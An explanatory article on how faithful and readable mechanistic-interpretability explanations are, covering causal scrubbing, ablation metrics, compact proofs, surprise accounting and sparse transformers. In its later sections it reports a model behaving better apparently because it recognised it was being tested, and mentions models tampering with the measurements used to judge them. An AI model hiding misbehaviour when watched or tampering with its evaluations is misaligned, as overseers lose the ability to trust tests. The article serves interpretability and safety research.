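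Formally, this requires a way to join two hypotheses into one that preserves any structure preserved by either. For experiments 3c and 3d, the adversary would require all the terms at each position to come from the same string. This turns both experiments back into 3a and returns the score to 77%.

Shlegeris later described the idea in terms of swaps. Causal scrubbing makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can, but if the hypothesis is correct, any selection of them should be harmless. One could therefore look for the selection that damages the model most. He also regretted calling causal scrubbing a test of hypotheses, and would rather have said that it calculates a strong prediction from the hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the model does.

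Whether an adversary can expose a false hypothesis depends on how much freedom it gets. In the graph that wrongly adds 2, an adversary who can only add detail would not expose the error. However finely the new details divide the inputs into groups, drawing at random within a group replaces 1 with −1 exactly as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. An adversary who can choose each replacement would always choose 1, making the error 4 when the original number was −1 and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3. But judging a hypothesis by its worst swaps gives less information about how wrong it is.

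Researchers can also rewrite a model's graph in many equivalent ways, and an adversary may want to use a rewriting that is incompatible with the one in the original hypothesis. Redwood had no general way to combine two such hypotheses. It reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, had worked on basically the same problem without solving it.

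Even with a working adversary, a high score would not prove an explanation correct. Redwood initially hoped for something like the software that checks mathematical proofs, but came to suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. It considers explanations of neural networks defeasible, meaning that a better argument found later can overturn a good one, so a high score after a thorough attack means only that nobody has yet found the missing detail.

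### One circuit, many ablations

These problems are not peculiar to causal scrubbing. Most research on circuits uses a simpler test, in which the researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how well the model still does the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the results depend on the way researchers carry out this test. They list six choices:

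- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections between them, or complete paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

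They compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The main case is the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The corrupted prompts use the same 15 sentence templates with three different names, so that no name is the right answer. The score is the gap between the right and wrong names' logits (the raw outputs that a model converts into probabilities) in the ablated model, divided by the same gap in the full model. If the gap is 4 in the full model and 3 in the ablated one, the circuit scores 75%.

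Like an average loss, this score can hide mistakes. Suppose the full model has a gap of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit alone has a gap of 8 on the first and 0 on the second. The average gap is 4 in both cases, so a score based on the averages would be 100%, even though the circuit fails completely on the second prompt.

The original researchers defined this circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues began by ablating connections instead. A test that keeps whole heads intact also keeps every connection between them, including those the circuit doesn't list. Twenty heads can have up to 190 connections between them. If a circuit lists 30 of these, the test may leave as many as 160 others working, and any of those could contribute to the score.

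The replacement value determines which information the test removes. Resampling and mean ablation preserve whatever information all the prompts share. Every prompt in this task calls for a name, so the ablated parts of the model can still supply the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to supply which name. Zero ablation removes that shared information too. The number of prompts used to compute a mean also matters. The mean of one prompt is a resampled activation, with all the details specific to that prompt. Over thousands of prompts, such details largely average out.

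Miller and colleagues found that scores were highly sensitive to such choices, including some that seem insignificant. They conclude that a published score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because changing the ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform. They report similar results for other known circuits in language models.

They left out tests that follow separate paths through the model, as causal scrubbing does, because these often need too much computation. Their measurements therefore do not show how sensitive causal scrubbing is. Causal scrubbing fixes some of the six choices, since it always resamples and starts from the parts that are important under the hypothesis. But researchers still choose the dataset, the baseline and how to divide the model.

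### Which claim does the evidence support?

A circuit can pass one reasonable test and fail another. For example, suppose a network contains two components, P and Q, that each work out the right answer to a true/false question, and the network answers True if either of them does. The right answer is True for half of the questions. A researcher proposes that P alone is the circuit.

Zero ablation here sets Q's output to False every time, so the network repeats P's output and is always right. Resampling replaces Q's output with the one it produced for an unrelated question. When the right answer is False, this makes the network output True half the time, and accuracy falls to 75%.

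The direction of the test matters as well. Take a normal prompt whose answer is True and a corrupted one whose answer is False:

| Test | Expected result if P is the circuit | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, with P's activation from the corrupted one | False | True |
| Corrupted prompt, with P's activation from the normal one | True | True |
| Normal prompt, with Q's activation from the corrupted one | True | True |
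| Corrupted prompt, with Q's activation from the normal one | False | True |

The second and third tests support the claim that P is enough to produce the answer True, while the first and fourth contradict the claim that the network needs P. If the normal answer is False and the corrupted answer is True, all four conclusions reverse, because the network still outputs True in every test. A researcher who reports only one test on one kind of prompt could call P the whole circuit or dismiss it as irrelevant.

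Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state more clearly what they are claiming, and don't recommend one correct ablation. In this example, the zero-ablation score of 100% shows that P can produce the answer when Q is silent, but it doesn't justify the much stronger claim that the network computes the answer in P. Nam and colleagues' results on Llama models suggest that such redundancy is common in real networks.

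In the example, P alone and Q alone both score 100% under zero ablation, so the score is no reason to prefer either. Miller and colleagues note that in automated circuit searches, the best circuit depends partly on the ablation, so two searches that use different ablations can return different circuits from the same model without either having failed.

Researchers can agree on the circuit and still disagree about what its parts represent. Suppose a network receives two bits, stores their sum in one node, and answers True if the sum is 1. We could hypothesize that the node represents the sum, or only whether the bits differ. Both hypotheses score 100% under causal scrubbing. The second is more specific if we count the swaps each permits, because it also permits swaps between a sum of 0 and a sum of 2. But predicting what another component could read from the node requires the first. Many more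 hypotheses can match perfectly if the maps between activations and variables are unrestricted, as Sutter and colleagues proved for causal abstraction.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tries to limit the candidate circuits with statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary parts. The researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work.

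A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. However, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. A score that measures only preserved behaviour would not have revealed this, because unnecessary connections rarely lower it. But they make the explanation longer, and each one looks like part of the mechanism.

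Minimality also depends on the ablation. In the example with P and Q, the circuit that contains both is not minimal under zero ablation, because removing either one doesn't lower accuracy. Under resampling, removing either one lowers accuracy to 75%, so both have to stay.

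## Can the price of readability be measured?

To measure how much accuracy a readable explanation loses, researchers need one number for its simplicity and another for its accuracy. Causal scrubbing measures only accuracy. In the parenthesis study, replacing *p* with *p*_adj lowered the scrubbed loss from 0.97 to 0.68 but added 400 fitted values, and the method can't show whether the gain in accuracy justified the added complexity. The measure of strength from Pîslar and colleagues counts the inputs an algorithm covers, but doesn't include the length of the algorithm's description.

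Two proposals from 2024 measure both the simplicity and the accuracy of an explanation. Compact proofs measure simplicity by the length of a proof and accuracy by the strength of the guarantee it gives. Surprise accounting measures both in bits, so one can add them.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If we understand how a model works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 small transformers. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The models have one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

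The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that takes much less computation than checking every sequence but still guarantees a minimum accuracy close to the real one.

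Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never returns more than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the result of running that calculation on the actual weights. Because the argument is short, the researchers use the number of operations in the calculation as the length of the proof.

The argument has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Causal scrubbing doesn't have this protection, because mistakes in a hypothesis can cancel each other out.

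### How the model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied one model in detail, then confirmed the main findings on all 151 models. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

The attention scores come mainly from a 64 × 64 table, with a row for the last number in the sequence (the query) and a column for the number the head may attend to (the key). This table is almost exactly rank one, so each entry is nearly the product of a row value and a column value. The largest rank-one component is about 620 times the size of the next. The row values are also nearly identical, so the score depends almost entirely on the key. The score rises by about 1.24 when the key increases by one, so each number gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times the weight of the number just below it. On the sequence 31, 30, 12, 5, the head gives about 77% of its attention to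 31 and 23% to 30.

Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

### Where the proofs lose accuracy

The longest of the shortened proofs simplifies each input sequence. It keeps the largest and last numbers and fills the other places with copies of these or one other number from the sequence. For example, it simplifies 31, 30, 12, 5 to sequences such as 31, 30, 30, 5 and 31, 12, 12, 5. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model of this kind is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it is right on the sequence itself. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers to check. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because the model hardly uses position.

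Shorter proofs use the claim about attention. If attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number, a proof can take the worst case over all third numbers at least some chosen gap below the largest, instead of checking each one. That leaves about 64², or 4,096, pairs of largest and last numbers to check. However, if another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as an error without checking it. With a gap of 2, it would count the sequence 31, 30, 12, 5 as an error.

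The proofs also lose accuracy by taking worst cases separately. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the right answer's lead on some inputs and subtracts 3 on the rest, while another part does the reverse. Their combined contribution is always 0, but their separate worst cases add up to −6. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the part of one contribution that depends on the shared input into the other contribution before taking the worst cases. This raised the average guarantee from 35% to 70% without noticeably lengthening the proof.

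They describe such a proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it fills the unexplained parts of the model with whatever values would hurt performance most. Resampling ablation uses typical values instead.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. This table gives averages for five of the strategies. The last column shows how much the explanation leaves open, which the researchers measure as the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model if the explanation's claims about its structure were true.

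| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also treat the attention scores as rank one | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| As above, with a cheaper check of the remaining error | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

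As the proof gets shorter, further compression weakens the guarantee much more. The step to three numbers makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The step to pairs makes it only 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

At this size, treating the attention scores as rank one halves the number of free parameters but doesn't save any operations, although it would with a much larger vocabulary. The computation saved by understanding the model is clearest on longer sequences, which Gross and colleagues tested on another 604 models. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof based on three numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88%.

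### Does a better explanation give a better guarantee?

Across all the proof strategies, those that use more understanding give weaker guarantees. But among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee is stronger when the understanding fits the model more closely. For example, proofs that treat a model's attention scores as rank one give better guarantees the closer the scores are to rank one. For one class of proofs, the fitted guarantee rises by about 8 points when the ratio of the two largest components goes from 400 to 800, though this ratio explains only 41% of the variation.

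Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are also more compressed, and compressing a model that isn't perfectly regular always loses something. Comparing two explanations fairly requires holding proof length fixed or checking whether one does better on both measures.

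The guarantee also depends on the mathematician's skill. When the researchers used a simpler method to bound the error of the rank-one description, the average guarantee fell from 67.5% to 28.4%, even though the model and the claim about its attention were the same. A weak guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is inaccurate or that nobody has found a good proof.

### When small errors pile up

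The rank-one description of the complete table of attention scores has a small error. The table is a product of several matrices, and describing each of those as rank one would shorten the proof further. But when Gross and colleagues tried this, the worst-case error in the table became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

A simple sum shows why this happens. If 10,000 unrelated errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1 in size. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100. To rule that out, a proof has to show that the errors don't reinforce each other in this way. The researchers found no shorter way to show this than multiplying out the matrices, which they were trying to avoid.

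They call these errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why the errors stay small. This would be a serious obstacle in large models, where errors can grow at every layer. It also limits what we can infer about readability from a poor guarantee, because the accuracy may be lost to noise that no short explanation could describe.

### Rival explanations and later proofs

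Compact proofs can help researchers choose between two explanations that seem plausible. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine.

An earlier explanation held that each neuron responds in the same way to all the rearrangements in certain sets, called cosets. Wu and colleagues added an account of how the neurons work together. They turned each explanation into a proof in the same way:

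1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other in the idealised network.
3. Find the most by which the real network could differ from it.
4. Count an input as correct only if the lead is bigger than the possible difference.

Their explanation makes the idealised network so symmetrical that running it once gives the lead for every pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while checking all the pairs took 2.20 seconds. The average guarantee was 50.4%, compared with 0% on every network for the coset explanation.

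The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half of the networks got a guarantee near 100% and most of the others got 0%. The weak guarantees led the researchers to discover that many of the failing networks did not work as their explanation described. Among the 55% of networks that matched the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

Causal interventions had been less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions used to test the coset explanation on a network it could not correctly describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. They also note that causal interventions don't measure simplicity separately from faithfulness. But they don't treat the 0% as strong evidence against the coset explanation, because their proof may have set the figure lower than necessary, and the explanation does describe real features of the neurons.

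Proofs become harder with an MLP, whose nonlinear neurons are difficult to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain how the MLP works in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. The MLP approximates an integral, with each of its 512 neurons contributing a rectangle to the area under a curve. A brute-force check showed that the approximation was off by 3% to 5%. Without trying every input, the researchers could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency of the curve.

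Most of this gap arises because the proof must allow for the curve being as steep as possible everywhere, and for overestimates in one region not cancelling underestimates in the next. Even so, the explanation improved the bound. On other trained models where the approximation was good, the median proven error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These figures describe error in the MLP's calculation, not the accuracy of the whole model.

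*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability, says that compact proofs directly optimise accuracy and simplicity. But so far, a person had needed to write each proof for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how researchers could instead derive a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe several layers.

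This works only in principle so far, because the errors are too large to guarantee anything about a full model. For MLP neurons, the largest obstacle is that several features act on the same neuron at once. The proof is simple if each neuron can be treated as responding only to its strongest feature, but in standard crosscoders that feature accounts for only about 30% of the total size of the features' inputs to the neuron.

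The researchers trained new crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, adding a penalty on everything but the strongest feature. The strongest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. At a share of 80%, the error was about 20% higher.

How much accuracy a more readable crosscoder loses depends on the measure. In the model's second layer, the crosscoder with the 80% share had a reconstruction error only a fifth higher than the standard one's, but it preserved only half as much of the model's performance. A milder penalty seems to offer a better tradeoff. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, the crosscoder with the milder penalty retained 63% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, while the standard crosscoder retained 10%.

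### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, even by accident. ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the best guess if the digits have no hidden pattern.

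For the models that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation that estimates the errors instead of bounding them came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But an estimate can be too high. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, the current goal is to make such estimates certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling.

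Without a proof, researchers need another way to score an explanation. ARC adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once we accept it.

The surprise of an event with probability *P* is log₂(1/*P*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of the explanation corresponds to proof length, and the surprise that remains after the explanation corresponds to the gap in the guarantee.

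ARC's example is a circuit of 15 AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. Its eight true/false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random but outputs True on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, we would treat each output as equally likely to be True or False, so the surprise of seeing True every time is 256 bits.

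| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also gives the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also gives the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs True three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. The NOT gates follow a pattern that makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of True to about 78%. Each AND gate in one half also matches an OR gate in the other. Together, these two patterns make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always True.

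The third row shows why a refinement should not be judged by itself. Describing the NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits. But without the NOT-gate pattern, the AND and OR gates would not explain the result.

The scores depend on which alternatives are considered. Calling the final gate an OR takes 1 bit only because the alternative was an AND. If a third kind of gate were also possible, it would take log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For a real network, there is no agreed list of alternatives.

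A similar sum appears in statistics as the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis *H* that minimises

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to record the data *D* with its help. More detail is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds.

Minimum description length is usually used to select a model for data. Given 256 answers that are all True, it would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs True. Surprise accounting instead keeps the original circuit and scores explanations of why that circuit always outputs True. A lookup table can also count as a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

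### Do 400 extra numbers pay for themselves?

We can use the same reasoning to estimate whether *p*_adj was worth its extra detail. The calculation is only illustrative, and neither Redwood Research nor ARC made it.

Suppose each of the 400 values takes 8 bits to write down, for a total of 3,200 bits. The scrubbed loss falls by 0.29, which is 0.29/ln 2, or about 0.42 bits per sequence. The break-even point is therefore

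3,200 / 0.42 ≈ 7,600 sequences.

Below that number, the exact triangle gives the shorter total description, and above it *p*_adj does.

Sampling error alone means the break-even point could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 17,000 sequences, taking two standard errors either way and assuming the two losses have independent errors. The number of bits counted for each value is also a guess. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that ARC compares with total surprise, counts about ½ log₂ *n* bits for each number fitted to *n* data points. That would lower the break-even point to about 6,000. If a formula with five fitted numbers could replace the list, the break-even point would drop to about 100.

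A more doubtful assumption is that the scrubbed loss measures the surprise that remains after an explanation. The loss is about 1.40 bits per sequence with *p* and 0.98 bits with *p*_adj, while recording whether each string is balanced takes 1 bit. By this measure, the explanation with *p* is worse than a list of answers, and the one with *p*_adj is hardly better.

Because both versions of the algorithm give the same answers, the 400 values only help predict which activations are interchangeable. The "sequences" in the calculation are therefore actually scrubbed runs. Drawing the swaps differently would change the result, as the spurious gains in experiments 3c and 3d showed.

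The calculation also leaves out human effort. It counts 8 bits of a number that nobody will read the same as 8 bits of an idea that takes a week to learn. Wu and colleagues' explanation makes the proof about three times as fast as checking every pair, but a reader has to learn some group theory to follow the explanation. Neither the proof length nor the bit count includes that learning time.

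## When is a readable but less accurate explanation good enough?

How accurate an explanation must be depends on its use. Someone who wants the main idea of how a model works can accept a lot of error. Predicting the model's answers on ordinary inputs requires an explanation that is right about most of them, while finding failures requires one that is right about the unusual inputs where the model goes wrong. To certify that nothing important is missing, people need an explanation with almost no error.

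### Getting the main idea

The account of the parenthesis checker is probably good enough for the first purpose. Its broad claim, that two heads check the count and a third checks the nesting, clearly beat a constant guess in experiment 1b. It also helped Chan and colleagues decide where to look next. The full explanation did poorly in experiment 4, but the broad claim is still useful as a starting point.

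People can also change a model's behaviour without understanding it well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that partial understanding was sufficient in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

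This is good evidence that an intervention can be useful even when the explanation behind it is crude, because researchers can measure the intervention's effect directly. But the 8% figure is informative only if subtracting the direction made the model less aware of the test and did not cause the bad behaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. To rule them out, researchers need to know more about what the direction does.

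### Familiar inputs and new ones

An explanation that predicts a model's behavior well on familiar inputs may not do so on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying attention heads and running the simplified models on new kinds of input.

They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the next bracket. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used it to attend to the last bracket still open. The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

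- They kept only the few directions along which the head's queries and keys vary most.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

The first two simplifications depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training strings. The third doesn't use any data.

With only four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering caused a similar gap. Anyone who relied on these simplified models would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

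Giving all the attention to one position had the opposite effect. This simplified model matched the original well on new patterns, but it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The simplified model left out the attention that the original wrongly gave to other brackets. The direction of the error therefore depends on the simplification, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that a model is always a little more capable than its explanation suggests.

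A simplified model with eight directions could explain only some of the original model's mistakes. The original's queries and keys partly encode whether the depth is odd or even, and when it made a mistake, it often attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. The simplified model made similar mistakes at shallower depths. But it did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded, and at greater depths its mistakes no longer resembled the original's.

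Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, simplified them by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code than for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

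One head mattered especially for repeated names, and further evidence suggested that it was an induction head. Reducing its queries and keys to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on these names to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on the new languages. But unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a bad simplification. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

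Including unusual inputs when fitting the simplification might help, but it may not be enough. A feature can matter for generalisation even if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations, and a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation would still discard it.

These models were small, and they were simplified by mechanical procedures rather than explained in words. A person writing an explanation might notice that a feature seems incomplete. Still, the result is a strong reason not to infer accuracy on new inputs from a good score on old ones. This caution also applies to the parenthesis checker, because all of its scrubbing scores come from random strings on which the model is nearly perfect. Nobody needs the explanation to predict the model's answers on more strings of this kind, because a rule that always gives the right answer matches the model 99.99%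 of the time.

### Predicting failures

That rule doesn't help predict the model's failures, because it never makes a mistake. The same is true of the explanation with the adjusted proportion, *p*_adj. Chan and colleagues proved that it classifies every string correctly, while the real model gets about one random string in 10,000 wrong.

Chan and colleagues suggested that estimating head 0.0's attention position by position could help predict adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make the model fail. They did not test this, so nobody knows whether the benefit would justify using roughly 11,000 numbers.

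A simpler account might still help if researchers look at how close the algorithm comes to a mistake. For example, a string of 40 parentheses that starts with `())(` and continues with 36 balanced ones passes the count test and fails the horizon test only at position 4, where *p* is 19/37, or about 0.514. Attention to earlier positions can bring this closer to 0.5. If *p*_adj describes the head well, such strings should be harder for the model than `())(()`, where *p* exceeds 0.5 by 0.167 before the adjustment. This prediction is also untested, but it needs far fewer numbers than a complete map of the head's attention.

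OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where a readable explanation did predict failures. The researchers trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

In one task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". The circuit works in three steps:

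1. The model marks every opening square bracket.
2. An attention head gives roughly equal weight to every token so far, which averages the marks. A larger average indicates deeper nesting.
3. A later head compares this value with a threshold and signals "]]" only if the value is high enough.

This resembles head 0.0 in the parenthesis checker, but the average is taken over all tokens so far, not just parentheses. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among ten tokens, for an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length has one, for an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

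The account therefore predicts two kinds of failure. Extra opening brackets before a flat list should make it look nested, and enough extra tokens should make a nested list look flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed both. They put unmatched brackets in a code comment and got the model to close a flat list with "]]". Long nested lists made even the full model predict "]" instead of "]]". This second attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar capability, which suggests that it doesn't depend on sparse training.

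The account was useful even though it describes only six channels and leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that also belong to the circuit. These omissions did less harm than one might expect, because the account keeps the averaging step, and the failures follow from that step. The textbook way to count nesting depth would have predicted no failure on long lists. An explanation intended for finding failures should therefore keep the model's shortcuts, even if they make the algorithm look worse.

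This is only one success, though, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity. They don't report how often such accounts predict failures that never happen. The verbal account predicts only the direction of each mistake. Predicting how long a list must be before the answer changes requires the actual activations and the threshold.

### Simplifying the model instead

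In the parenthesis study, Chan and colleagues kept the model fixed and simplified the explanation, which made it less accurate. Gao and colleagues instead simplified the model itself, using sparse weights. A short description of such a model can be quite accurate, but the model is less capable.

Gao and colleagues measure capability by how well a model predicts its training data, and interpretability by how few connections its circuits need. At a similar level of capability, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. When they kept a model's total size fixed and set more weights to zero, its circuits got smaller but its predictions got worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability.

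Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues say the method is unlikely ever to reach the most capable systems. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Some progress has been made beyond the hand-picked circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were individually interpretable. This was not true of the dense models used for comparison. This result supports the claim that sparse training makes models more readable, but explaining each weight separately doesn't yet explain what the weights do together.

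Researchers could also use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with learned maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed a feature for quotation mark type in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The sparse model is then itself a simplified explanation of the dense one, and it might match the dense model on familiar code but diverge from it elsewhere, as the simplified bracket models did.

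### Certifying that nothing is missing

An average score is a poor basis for certification. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in 100,000, and an explanation leaves out the rule responsible. If the omission adds 10 to the loss on each such input, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. On the scale used for the parenthesis checker, the explanation would still recover 99.998% of the loss. A test with 2,000 reference inputs would have about a 2% chance of including any of the dangerous inputs.

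A better average would hardly help, because one would have to show that the unexplained part of the model cannot contain anything dangerous. In an interview with Robert Wiblin about the race to read AI minds, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he no longer expects interpretability to provide that guarantee, though he doesn't think anything else will either. He still considers the field useful for safety and doesn't want people to give up on it.

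This seems right for the explanations in words discussed so far. Compact proofs are an exception, because their guarantees hold even if the explanation is wrong. But they exist only for very small models, and they guarantee only performance on a precisely defined task. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of "contains nothing dangerous" for a language model.

### Redwood's later assessment

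Buck Shlegeris drew a more pessimistic conclusion from causal scrubbing. In his review of the work, speaking only for himself, he said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. These results helped persuade his group to abandon the field a few months later, and he was glad they did. He thought nobody had produced a highly faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and he didn't expect anyone to.

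He therefore no longer considered measures of faithfulness very important. He recommended that people who work with a model's internals instead test their methods on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to judge it.

Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated similar doubts in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The dialogue opens with the sceptical position that existing work doesn't explain much of models' performance, so it is probably far from useful, although it is hard to be confident about a new field. One reader replied that most researchers in the field probably don't think their work has to explain nearly all of a model's performance to be useful.

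Some researchers want to use "circuit" for something less than a complete explanation. A reader of Shlegeris's review asked whether he would also rule out finding a small set of components that does a task, without labelling what each one computes. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand.

The distinction is reasonable because causal scrubbing can be too strict a test of whether a set of components matters. A wrong label can ruin the score even when the components are the right ones. But a researcher who says that a head computes the horizon test is making a stronger claim, which calls for the stricter test. Gao and colleagues similarly say that full confidence in their circuits, which they tested with mean ablation, would require some form of causal scrubbing.

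The evidence supports Shlegeris's pessimism about complete explanations more than it supports giving up on partial ones. Explaining even the small induction model required a growing list of exceptions. But the bracket-counting account predicted model failures even though it didn't pass a full scrubbing test, and finding adversarial examples is one of the practical tests Shlegeris proposed.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

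In December 2025, this disagreement became a debate about the direction of the field. Nanda and his colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to a "pragmatic" approach. They now choose a problem relevant to safety, find a task where they can measure progress, and try simple methods first.

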